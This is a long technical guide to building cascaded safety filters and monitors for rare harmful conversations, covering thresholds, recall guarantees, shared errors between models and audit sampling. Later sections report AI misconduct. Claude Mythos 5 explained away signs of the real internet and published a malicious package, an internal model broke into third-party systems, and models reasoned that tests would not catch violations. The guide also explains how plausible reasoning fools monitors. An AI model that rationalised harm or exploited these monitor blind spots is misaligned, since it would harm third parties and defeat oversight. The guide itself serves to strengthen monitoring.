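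That error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, which suits a system that blocks users. A search calls for roughly the opposite weighting, because a false alarm only adds one more item to read, while a missed item never reaches the stronger review. A team that uses a production blocker's flags as its first stage therefore inherits a threshold chosen to avoid annoying customers. It would do better to keep the blocker's raw scores and set its own, lower threshold.

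### Deciding which records deserve a second look

The simplest rule escalates every record that scores above a threshold. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski, 2026) describes a version with two thresholds. The lower one controls recall, because the system rejects everything below it, and the upper one controls precision, because the system accepts everything above it unchecked. For rare harm, the upper threshold saves little review, because few records score that high and someone will want to read them anyway.

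Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared one threshold with two, using Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question written by a developer. They tested 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless. When they blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, the chatbot answered 17 of the harmful prompts and failed to answer 27 of the harmless ones. They then blocked only prompts that scored 0.9 or more, let those below 0.3 through, and had Jev review the chatbot's replies to the rest. With this setup, the chatbot answered 40 harmful prompts and failed to answer 10 harmless ones. Of the 40, 11 had scored below 0.3, so their replies were not reviewed. Jev had cleared the replies to the other 29 without seeing the prompts. After retuning, two thresholds worked modestly better than one, but not consistently on prompts held out from the tuning.

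Another rule escalates the records on which the filter is least certain. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies this rule inside a single probe, which calculates its simple terms first and adds terms that take more compute only for inputs whose classification is still uncertain. This often works as well as calculating every term. But an uncertainty rule never escalates records that the filter confidently misclassifies, and in a search for rare harm, these make up many of the harmful records missed.

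Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, propose escalating a record when a second opinion is likely to help. They define the benefit for record x with true label y as

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

which is the probability that the stronger model gives to the correct label, minus the probability that the probe gives to it. The correct label is unknown when a new record arrives. They therefore calculate v on labelled examples and train another small probe to predict it from the same activations. The system consults the stronger model whenever the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold.

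One of their examples comes from a task in which the probe had to separate high-stakes conversations from low-stakes ones. A user asks how best to damage someone's car, and the chatbot explains how to puncture a tyre. The probe confidently rated this low-stakes, while the stronger model was almost certain that it was high-stakes, so the benefit was about +1.00, the highest possible. An uncertainty rule ranked the conversation 100th out of 128 for review, far outside a 20% budget, but the new rule escalated it. The uncertainty rule made the opposite mistake on a report of a wrist scan. The probe correctly rated the report low-stakes, but the rule ranked it 24th and sent it to the stronger model, which got it wrong.

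When the budget let the stronger model read 35% of records, the new rule beat the uncertainty rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive record scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) When the stronger model was actually worse than the probe on average, the advantage grew to 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy, mainly because the new rule stopped sending records to the stronger model when its output would have made the results worse.

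It's not clear how well this would carry over to the running example. A budget of 35% is far larger than 2%, and about half of the test records were positive. The formula also gives a corrected false alarm the same weight as a recovered case. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, nearly all the records that would benefit from a second opinion are harmless ones that the probe scored too high. A search team would have to give far more weight to benefits on harmful records, and it would need enough harmful records to train the extra probe. Even with a strong second model, the predicted benefit had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the actual benefit.

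### Setting a threshold with a recall guarantee

A team usually wants to say something like "this threshold keeps at least 90% of the harmful records". Database researchers have worked on this problem since before large language models were common. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, had biologists as partners who wanted every frame with a hummingbird in nine months of video, about 1.4 billion frames, of which fewer than 0.1% showed one. Their method, SUPG, works as follows:

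1. Choose a recall target, such as 90%, an acceptable chance of missing the target, such as 5%, and the number of records that the stronger model may label.
2. Run the cheap filter on every record.
3. Draw a random sample in which high-scoring records are more likely to appear, and have the stronger model label it.
4. For each possible threshold, estimate recall from the sample, weighting each positive by one over its inclusion probability.
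5. Subtract a margin for sampling error, and pick the highest threshold whose recall still meets the target.
6. Return every record above that threshold, plus any positives found in the sample below it.

The third step matters because the company can expect to find only one harmful conversation if it labels 10,000 drawn uniformly. Sampling in proportion to the filter's score finds more, but it takes too few labels from the discard set, the 9.8 million conversations below the threshold. Suppose these each score 0.0001 and the 200,000 above the threshold each score 0.64. Only about 76 of the 10,000 labels would go to the discard set. Kang and colleagues use the square root of the score, which sends about 3,800 labels there. They also mix in some uniform draws in case the scores are misleading.

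The margin in the fifth step turns an estimate into a guarantee. Without it, a team that picks the threshold where estimated recall is exactly 90% will fall short of 90% actual recall about half the time, and Kang and colleagues found that an earlier system did so. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise warns that choosing a threshold on a validation set doesn't guarantee recall.

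SUPG's margin relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. Zeighami and colleagues found that SUPG sometimes missed its target more than 75% of the time when the user had allowed a 10% failure rate. Their method, BARGAIN, uses bounds that hold for samples of any size. The version that targets accuracy starts with the strictest threshold, labels enough records to decide whether it meets the target, and then moves to the next, stopping when a threshold appears to fail. For searches with a recall target, BARGAIN improved precision by up to 19% over SUPG.

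*Learn then Test* (2021) reaches the same kind of guarantee through hypothesis tests. The team lists candidate thresholds and, for each, adopts the pessimistic hypothesis that it misses too much. It then calculates from labelled calibration data how surprising the results would be if that hypothesis were true. The team keeps the thresholds for which it can reject the hypothesis and, in a search, picks the one that escalates fewest records. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out one suitable test. If the highest acceptable miss rate is α and the filter misses a smaller share q of m harmful calibration cases, the p-value is

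p = exp(−2m(α − q)²)

For a 90% recall target, α is 0.10. A filter that misses 5% of 600 harmful cases gets p = 0.0498, barely under the usual limit of 0.05. A filter that misses none needs 150 cases to pass. This formula is safe for many kinds of error, but it requires more cases than necessary for simple hits and misses, where an exact binomial test needs only the 29 cases calculated earlier.

Testing many thresholds also adds risk, because if a team tries 100 and none is good enough, a few may still pass by luck. One remedy is to fix the order in advance, start with the lowest and safest threshold, and stop at the first that fails. Pona and colleagues compared this approach with choosing a threshold by its observed accuracy. They required at least 80% accuracy and allowed a 10% chance of falling short. Over 500 random splits of the data, fixed-order testing fell short in 5.6% of trials,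 compared with 43.6% when they chose by observed accuracy. But fixed-order testing sent 45% of records to the stronger model, compared with 21%, and in about a third of trials it found no threshold that it could certify.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

These database methods treat the stronger model's label as the truth. *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, hamel.dev's summary of BARGAIN, says explicitly that the target measures agreement with the stronger model, not with people. If the stronger model fails to recognise some kind of harm, the first stage can discard examples of it without lowering measured recall.

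A worse problem arises when harm is rare, because most of the stronger model's harmful labels can be wrong. Suppose the company's second stage would recognise 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations but wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is 10,000 conversations. It would then label 10,900 conversations harmful, and 92% of those labels would be wrong. A first stage that passed on all the false alarms and none of the real cases would have a recall of 92% measured against these labels, which would meet a 90% target. Having people check the calibration records that the stronger model labels harmful would prevent this, and there are few enough of these records to make that practical. These checks would not recover harm that the stronger model had overlooked.

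The guarantee also applies only to records like those in the calibration data. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev blocked 517 of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 181 of 200 from XSTest. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that AdvBench prompts scored 0.98 on average, so they stay above almost any threshold. A team that calibrated on AdvBench would measure 99% recall and expect the same on live traffic, but the same threshold gives about 90% on XSTest. Real conversations may be harder to screen than either collection. Calibrating on a random sample of the records to be searched avoids this problem at first, although live traffic can later drift away from the sample.

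Random samples, however, contain very few positives. In the invented SUPG sample, about 6,200 of the 10,000 labeled conversations are above the threshold, and about 25 of those are harmful. The other 3,800 come from the discard set, where only 1 conversation in 49,000 is harmful, so there is about a 7% chance that they include any harmful ones. If they include none, the estimated recall is 100%, but the data are also compatible with as many as 7,700 harmful conversations in the discard set. With 800 harmful conversations above the threshold, the lower bound on recall is then about 9%. To meet a 90% recall target, the procedure would have to lower the threshold until it escalated almost everything.

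Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a dataset contains few positives, no method can guarantee a recall target and also deliver useful precision. They instead offer a weaker guarantee, designed to hold on realistic data but not in the worst case. Labelling about 500 records, as hamel.dev describes, is reasonable for sorting documents into common categories. But a random sample of 500 of the company's conversations would contain no harmful case about 95% of the time.

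Published tests rarely run into this problem because they use balanced data. Pona and colleagues had about 555 records for testing thresholds, of which around 280 were positive. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to label about 2.8 million randomly sampled conversations to find 280 harmful ones. The guarantee is mathematically sound in both settings, but a test on balanced data does not show that a team could label enough conversations when harmful ones are this rare. A team can instead certify a threshold on a collection of known harmful cases, provided it says that the recall applies to cases like those.

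### Requiring two filters to agree, or accepting either

A team can run two filters instead of perfecting one. Suppose each filter catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and escalates 2% of the harmless ones, and their results are unrelated.

| Rule | Harmful conversations escalated | Harmless conversations escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 800 | 200,000 |
| Both must flag the record | 640 | 4,000 |
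| Either may flag the record | 960 | 396,000 |

Requiring agreement can never raise recall above that of the weaker filter, and accepting either flag can never lower it below that of the stronger. How far recall moves depends on how much the two sets of catches overlap:

recall of either = recall of A + recall of B − recall of both

If both filters catch the same 800 of the 1,000 conversations, the second adds nothing, whether we require both to flag a conversation or accept a flag from either. If each still catches 800 but they overlap as little as possible, requiring both flags finds 600 and accepting either finds all 1,000.

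Two filters that rely on different signals are therefore a better pair than two versions of the same classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that scores on attempted attacks agreed less closely between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and used less compute. Averaging is a compromise between the two rules in the table, since a high score from one filter can outweigh a slightly low score from the other but not an extremely low one.

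For the same amount of reading, adding a second filter can recover more lost cases than lowering the first filter's threshold. In the earlier example, the company doubled the escalated set to 400,000 by lowering one filter's threshold and recovered 100 of its 200 lost cases. Escalating every record flagged by either of two filters with unrelated errors would produce a set of about the same size and recover 160. Real filters will recover fewer, because a conversation that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

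Requiring two monitors to agree makes sense when the next step is expensive or punitive, such as banning a user, but it is a poor way to look for unknown cases. Teams can adopt this requirement without noticing. A cascade requires agreement if its second stage can reject what the first escalated, so its recall falls at every stage. A researcher who studies only the conversations that two monitors flagged, in order to have clean examples, also requires agreement and will mostly see harm that both detect easily.

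## Finding out which kinds of harm the filter misses

The first stage in the running example misses most of the implicit harm, but the company doesn't know this. Few implicit cases reach the second stage, so the company could reasonably conclude that implicit harm is uncommon. To discover the mistake, it has to guess which kinds of harm its filter misses and then test the guess. Published tests of safety filters can help it guess, although most use invented or translated examples rather than ordinary traffic.

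### Harm without telltale words

A filter that learns from examples tends to pick up the vocabulary of harmful texts, so it does worse on harm expressed in ordinary words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured this for hate speech in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, using about 140 statements per language that demean a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. In English, a keyword list missed 61% of them and a toxicity classifier missed 42%. Qwen3Guard, a guard model (a language model trained to judge whether text is safe), missed 15% in its smallest version and 9% in a larger one.

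The test also included harmless look-alikes, such as statements that quote hate in order to condemn it. The keyword list flagged 53% of these and only 39% of the hateful statements, so reversing its verdicts would have improved its results. PolyGuard, another guard model, missed under 1% of the hate but flagged 61% of the look-alikes. That may be acceptable in a first stage, because ordinary traffic presumably contains far fewer look-alikes than this test. A team would have to run the model on its own records to see how many it escalates.

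A polite, professional tone also hides harm. For *BabelSafe* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues generated requests in 13 language settings that break rules taken from AI regulations and policy documents, then rewrote them as professional or bureaucratic inquiries. The larger Qwen3Guard model caught 44% of the plain requests and 4% of the rewritten ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, caught 94% and 72%.

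Sometimes it is impossible to tell from a message alone whether it is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a child might receive from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise. They know of no public test set, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams. Evidence on harm without telltale words therefore comes largely from hate speech, and nobody really knows how well filters recognise grooming, coercion or scams.

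### Short passages in long records

A harmful paragraph is easier to miss in a long transcript than on its own. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed harmful passages inside harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall across 13 guard models fell from 76% to 25%.

The extra length alone could have caused this, so they also filled the long records with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 points instead of 51. Most of the original loss therefore came from other text diluting the harmful passage. As the surrounding text grew, the share of the models' attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The probes that averaged their scores over a whole prompt failed in a similar way.

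Some models lost much more recall than others. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, partly because it stopped producing readable verdicts, while gpt-oss-safeguard's fell only from 84% to 69%. On average, the models recognised harmless records about equally well at both lengths, so a team that tracks only false alarms would miss the drop in recall.

One remedy is to cut each record into chunks and escalate it if any chunk scores highly. Chen and colleagues improved the average performance of six guard models by 22% across five benchmarks, using chunk settings adapted to the length of the record. Chunking also causes more false alarms, because each additional chunk is another chance to raise one.

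### Harm spread over many turns or conversations

Chunking doesn't help when no single chunk is harmful. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had Claude write romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in one conversation, and who apparently sent them with few or no changes. Writing one such message is ordinary help. The repetition worried the researchers, and a filter that scores each exchange separately can't detect it.

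The pattern may also run across conversations. Sharma and colleagues argue that episodes which seem innocuous on their own can compound, but privacy restrictions limited them to analysing single transcripts. If a user has 50 such conversations and the first stage escalates each independently with a probability of 5%, there is a 92% chance that it escalates at least one. But the second stage would then read a mild conversation on its own and probably reject it. To catch the pattern, some stage has to group records by user, which a company's privacy rules may forbid.

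Good measurements of this loss are hard to find, but research on grooming explains the mechanism. Sabadin and colleagues summarise an analysis of 24 chat logs in which offenders built trust through praise, small talk and questions about daily activities. However, the offenders were talking to adult decoys, and the analysis did not test any filter.

### Languages and dialects

Filters see most of their training examples in a few languages, so they have less chance to learn what harm looks like in the others. Sabadin and colleagues tested five filters in 11 languages on hateful statements without telltale words. Four of the languages show the range:

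| Share of implicit hate missed | English | German | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 61% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 42% | 40% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15% | 33% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 9% | 16% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 1% | 6% | 16% | 40% |

The larger Qwen3Guard model missed fewer cases than the small one in English and German but more in Arabic and Hindi. A cascade with the small model first and the large one second could catch at most 85% of these statements in English and 23% in Hindi. PolyGuard missed fewer, partly because it flagged more statements overall, harmless ones included. In Arabic and Hindi, it was little better than chance at ranking hate above harmless look-alikes, even though it was trained on both languages. All three guard models were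 used outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot.

A low false-alarm rate can make a filter seem to treat speakers of a language well even when it misses harmful content in that language. The keyword list flagged none of the harmless Hindi statements, but it also flagged none of the hateful ones, because it was searching for words in Hindi's own script and the statements were written in another.

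Filters have generally done worse outside English in other tests too. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that existing guard models caught a smaller share of unsafe prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English. Dialects of English can also lower recall, though by less. For *Not Safe for All* (2026), Kim, Choi and Kim had a language model rewrite harmful image requests in several dialects. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 30.0% of the originals, 26.9% of the versions in African American English and 25.4% of those in Jamaican English.

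However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of the 61 chatbot configurations it tested were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The study measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether a filter detected them, but it is a reason to test the filter in each language instead of assuming which languages it handles worst.

### Specialist subjects

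A filter that lacks specialist knowledge of a field can miss a harmful purpose behind the field's technical terms. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so answering the request could help someone mislead investors.

Researchers scored filters on financial, medical and legal prompts using F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

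| F1 on harmful prompts | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 66.3% | 41.2% | 65.9% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% |

If a good share of the test prompts were harmful, an F1 near zero means the filter caught almost none of them. The figures for the two guard models are harder to interpret, because a low F1 can come from missed harm or from false alarms. Choi and colleagues also had people with relevant expertise check only the finance labels. Recall by profession, measured on questions that professionals actually asked, would be much better evidence.

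### Behaviour without a category

A filter will miss a record, even one it interprets perfectly, if nobody has set it to flag that kind of behaviour. BabelSafe's rules include obligations on AI developers and deployers, which fit poorly into the general risk categories that many guard models use. This is probably one reason the larger Qwen3Guard model caught fewer than half of even the plain requests.

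Anthropic found an example in its own models. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away signs that it was on the real internet during the incident in which it published a malicious software package. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says it had not tracked it closely or measured it across training runs until it investigated the incidents. Classifiers then flagged milder forms in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for each of five models.

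In Mythos 5's training, the most common form was an argument that the tests would not check for a violation, which accounted for 42% of flagged episodes. The argument that the setting wasn't real accounted for only 0.5%. A team that built its new category only from the published incident would have missed nearly all the related behaviour.

### Mild and borderline cases

Harm varies in severity, and a filter with one threshold has to draw the line somewhere. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for cases that it classifies as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. On the shortest records in LongGuard, the 8-billion-parameter model caught 88% of the harmful records when Chen and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag, and 57% when they didn't. The model had therefore labelled nearly a third of the harmful records "controversial".

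Escalating everything with the middle label would catch more mild cases, but it can also add many harmless ones to the review. When Sabadin and colleagues tried this with the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, it flagged 78% to 85% of harmless look-alikes in ten languages. A team that studies severe harm, as the disempowerment study did, may decide that the mild cases aren't worth this much reading.

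### Misconduct with a plausible excuse

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss harmful actions if the reasoning makes them look permitted. Anthropic checks its internal transcripts after the fact with a monitor that consists of Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second-stage filter. It tested this monitor on three of the four real-world incidents, and the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted and flag about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

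However, removing the reasoning can make the monitor miss other harm. In another incident, an internal research model broke into third-party systems, then concluded in its reasoning that they were real and described the harm it had done. The monitor flagged only that reasoning and none of the messages, tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear. A team could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and escalate a transcript if either run flags it. That would have caught all three incidents, at roughly twice the cost.

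A filter can also miss harmful actions because of the setting they occur in. A different Anthropic classifier, which blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks this is because the attack looked unusually similar to a normal security exercise, and the classifier's instructions allowed the intended activities of such exercises.

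Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced the same problem in an experiment. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, towards behaviours such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that forbade those behaviours. The longer they trained it, the more often it broke the principles and justified doing so in its reasoning. The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B. In a growing number of cases, it flagged a violation when shown only the final answer but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning.

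The reasoning misled a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most 2 of 60 cases. But using a stronger monitor doesn't always prevent the problem. Mythos 5's reasoning misled Opus 4.8, which is far stronger than both Flash-Lite and the less capable monitor.

### Why a stronger second stage can miss the same cases

A second stage has more capacity than the first, but it is often trained on similar data and given the same written policy and the same version of the record. If the first stage misjudges a record because the policy has no category for it, because a model has explained it away, or because it is in a language that both models handle poorly, the second may well misjudge it for the same reason.

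Suppose the company checks the first stage by running the second stage over the entire discard set, which contains 40 explicit and 160 implicit cases. The second stage recognises 36 of the explicit cases but only 16 of the implicit ones, because it shares the first stage's weakness. It has already recognised 700 explicit and 20 implicit cases among the escalated records.

| Harmful conversations | Explicit | Implicit | Total |
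|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated, and recognised by the second stage | 700 | 20 | 720 |
| Discarded, and recognised by the second stage | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| First-stage recall against the second stage's labels | 95% | 56% | 93% |
| True first-stage recall | 95% | 20% | 80% |

Even if people remove every false alarm, the company will conclude that the first stage catches 93% of all harm and more than half of implicit harm. The check took 9.8 million readings by the stronger reviewer and still missed 144 of the 160 implicit cases that the first stage had discarded.

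Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured shared errors directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared Jev, the cheap yes-or-no model that also appeared as a guardrail, with three language models that cost 29 to 325 times as much. All four graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too. A cascade with Jev as the first stage was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, even with the best possible thresholds.

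The task here was grading rather than harm detection. Jev and the language models were also all harsher than the human raters on most of the graded scales, which would make them agree on some wrong answers even if they were not otherwise similar. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expensive model will correct a cheap one's mistakes.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

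effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine language models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models (9 / 4.13). All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

Models from the same family tend to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used leading models to grade other models' answers and found that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. A team that scores a small model against labels from a larger model in the same family should expect similarly inflated scores.

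Using a second stage from another provider may help, and giving it different evidence, such as the transcript without the reasoning, may help more. But the second stage can review only what the first escalates, so it never reviews the transcripts of anyone who evades the weaker first stage.

### Breaking recall down by type

The most direct test is to collect labelled harmful cases of each type, run the filter on them, and calculate recall for each type. The types can come from the patterns above, such as language, record length, subject and severity.

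Comparing miss rates between languages is misleading when each language has few cases. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with 100 cases each and the same true miss rate of 10%. The highest and lowest measured miss rates still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, purely by chance. They recommend randomly shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. A team needs about 200 cases per language to detect one language with a miss rate of 20% when the others are at 10%, and about 800 per language to detect one at 15%.

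These numbers apply to each group the team compares. Eleven languages, three lengths and four subjects make 132 combinations, which would require 26,400 cases at 200 each. Few teams have that many, so it makes sense to start with the two or three divisions that seem most likely to matter.

Labelling errors can also look like misses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a small guard model's miss rate on an English benchmark fell from 9.5% to 3.1% after the labels were corrected. It helps to read the apparent misses before trying to fix the filter. A team should also recheck some of the apparent catches, because correcting labels among the misses alone can raise measured recall but not lower it.

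A breakdown by type cannot reveal a type that isn't on the list. It can also hide poor results for one group within an acceptable overall figure for its type. If Sabadin and colleagues' test had contained Hindi in both scripts, a single figure for Hindi could have hidden the failure in Latin script.

### Known positives from outside the search

Cases from user reports, other teams or outside investigators reveal misses that the company might not have thought to test for. Suppose complaints lead it to 60 harmful conversations, 40 explicit and 20 implicit. It finds that the first stage escalated 38 of the explicit ones and 4 of the implicit ones. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of recall on implicit cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. But even the top of that range is far below the recall on explicit cases, so the company has learned that the first stage is worse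 at catching implicit harm.

Complaints won't reveal harm that users don't notice or don't mind. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions that might distort their beliefs, values or actions, so complaints are a poor way to find such interactions. Cases from another team won't help much either if the team found them with a similar filter, because they will be the kind that such filters catch.

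### Planted cases

A team can also write harmful records, or adapt real ones, and mix them in with the ordinary records. It keeps the list of planted records hidden from the filters and the reviewers, and counts how many remain after each stage. This tests the whole search, including whether long files load and whether reviewers reach the end of their queue. The team needs to remove the planted records before it counts real cases.

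Planting also lets a team change one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues could separate the effect of dilution from that of length because they controlled both, which would have been very difficult with natural transcripts. But a team can plant only what it can imagine. Anthropic wrote that its testing had never included a security exercise that showed some signs of being simulated and others of being real, and that had no solution within its permitted scope. Its models encountered roughly that situation in the real incidents.

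A filter's recall on planted cases usually overstates its recall on real cases when it learned from similar material. For ExpGuard, for example, Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate prompts from technical terms on Wikipedia, then used them both to train a guard model and to test it. The model's F1 on their test was 93.3%, but it fell to 85.3% when they removed the specialist prompts from the training data. Its average on public benchmarks barely changed, from 85.7% to 85.1%. Some of the eight-point difference will come from real knowledge of finance, medicine and law, but some may come from familiarity with the way GPT-4o phrases a harmful question about a Wikipedia term, and the two can't be separated using this test.

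Model-written tests make a filter look better than it is for several reasons. A model that writes test cases from a category's description tends to reuse the description's words, and a filter trained on that model's output has already learned its patterns. For instance, some of the test prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used for their probes were disguised in the same ways as the training prompts. Quality checks also tend to remove ambiguous cases, which a filter is most likely to miss. BabelSafe kept an example only if at least four of five language models agreed on its label, and ExpGuard dropped any example on which its three labelling models could not reach a majority.

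Simulated misconduct can also leave out some kinds of harm. Anthropic built a replica of the faulty security exercise and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. The model took a severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, enough to provide plenty of transcripts for testing a monitor. But in every harmful run, the model described at least part of the situation as fake. Testing a monitor only on these transcripts would not show whether it can catch a model that harms people it admits are real.

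It helps if the people who write the planted cases have not seen the filter's training data or the category descriptions. It also helps to compare the filter's scores on planted cases with its scores on harmful cases from user complaints. If the planted cases average 0.95 and the complaint cases average 0.60, the planted ones are too easy, and the recall measured on them will be too high.

### Disagreement between unlike filters

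A second filter can help find records that the first wrongly discarded if the two make different mistakes. In Kim, Choi and Kim's dialect tests, rewriting harmful requests in African American English lowered the recall of OpenAI's filter by 3 points but raised that of another filter, LatentGuard, by 15. Records that only LatentGuard flags would be a good place to look for missed harm in that dialect, although LatentGuard also raises more false alarms on it.

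In the earlier example of two filters with unrelated errors, the second filter flags about 196,000 conversations that the first discarded, and 160 of them are harmful. That rate, about 1 in 1,200, is 40 times the rate in the discard set as a whole, but harmful conversations are still too rare for people to find by reading through everything flagged. The company could send the flagged conversations to its second stage, or have people read a sample of those with the highest scores.

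Disagreement cannot reveal harm that both filters miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods which infer errors from disagreement usually assume that models err independently, and that these methods fail when models share errors. If a panel of yes-or-no filters is unanimously wrong about a record, as the nine judges were on 51 items, nobody will review it. A low rate of disagreement also doesn't show that the filters are good, because two copies of the same bad filter would never disagree.

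Testing one model for consistency avoids part of this problem. A team can ask the model whether a record breaks a rule and, separately, whether it complies with the rule. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, at least one answer is wrong, and a person can look at the record. The test won't catch a model whose answers are consistent but wrong.

### Review without fixed categories

Unlike all these methods, open-ended review starts with the records instead of some idea of what counts as harm. People can read a varied selection and write down anything that troubles them. Alternatively, a model can write a short description of each record, software can group similar descriptions, and people can read the groups. Sharma and colleagues used grouped descriptions to find patterns such as users addressing Claude as "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions.

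The selection has to include discarded records. If the company groups only the 200,000 conversations that its first stage escalated, it may find new patterns, but only among records the filter already flagged. It could instead describe and group a random sample of 50,000 discarded conversations, then ask reviewers to look for groups that no existing category covers.

Open-ended review suits behaviour that is common but unnamed, like the biased reasoning in 2% to 4% of Anthropic's training episodes. A random 500 episodes would have contained roughly 10 to 20 examples, enough for an attentive reader to notice a pattern. Open-ended review is poor at finding rare harm. A random 50,000 of the company's discarded conversations would contain about one harmful case on average, and a group of one is easy to overlook. The descriptions also depend on what the describing model detects. If the model treats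 the setting as simulated because the transcript says so, it will write "completes a simulated security exercise", and the record will be placed in a large group of harmless ones.

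## Estimating recall from the discarded records

Planted cases, complaints and second filters can show that a filter misses implicit harm, but not how many cases it has missed in real traffic. To estimate that, the company needs an audit sample: records drawn at random from the discard set, with known probabilities, and checked for harm. If the sample contains missed cases, the company can use them to estimate the total in the discard set and then calculate recall. But only 200 of the 9.8 million discarded conversations are harmful, so a sample of ordinary size will probably contain none.

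### When an audit finds nothing

If reviewers check 3,000 discarded conversations drawn at random, there is a 94% chance that none of them is harmful. Finding none would rule out a high rate of harm among the discarded conversations, but the filter could still have missed many harmful ones.

If a share p of the discard set is harmful, the chance that n random records are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

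(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 clean records the bound is 1 in 1,000, so there could be up to 9,800 missed cases among the 9.8 million. The first stage escalated 800 harmful conversations, so its recall could be as low as 800 out of 10,600, or 7.5%.

The same result sounds much better when stated as the share of discarded conversations that are harmless. The company could truthfully report, with 95% confidence, that this share is at least 99.9%. But a filter that discarded all 10 million conversations would exceed that figure, because 99.99% of them are harmless.

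A larger sample tightens the bound slowly.

| Random discards checked, none harmful | Missed cases could be as many as | Recall could be as low as | Chance of a clean sample if 200 cases are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,800 | 7.5% | 94% |
| 30,000 | 980 | 45% | 54% |
| 147,000 | 200 | 80% | 5% |
| 331,000 | 89 | 90% | 0.1% |

Bounding the misses at 200 takes about 147,000 clean records, which is close to the 200,000 that the second stage reads in the search itself. And a company whose filter really does miss 200 cases would hardly ever get a clean sample of that size. It would find about three harmful records. Three finds give the right estimate, 200 misses, but the upper bound is then about 520, so recall could be as low as 61%. To show that its recall is at least 80%, a filter has to be a good deal better than that. (The same shortage of positives limits the recall guarantees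 for thresholds.)

These calculations treat the 800 escalated cases as known, but the company has confirmed only 684, because the second stage rejected 80 and the human reviewers another 36. It can audit those later losses in the same way, with far less work. About 1 in 2,500 of the conversations that the second stage rejected is harmful, so a random sample of 20,000 would contain about eight harmful ones. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises sellers of legal search software for leaving out such losses and reporting only their own tool's recall.

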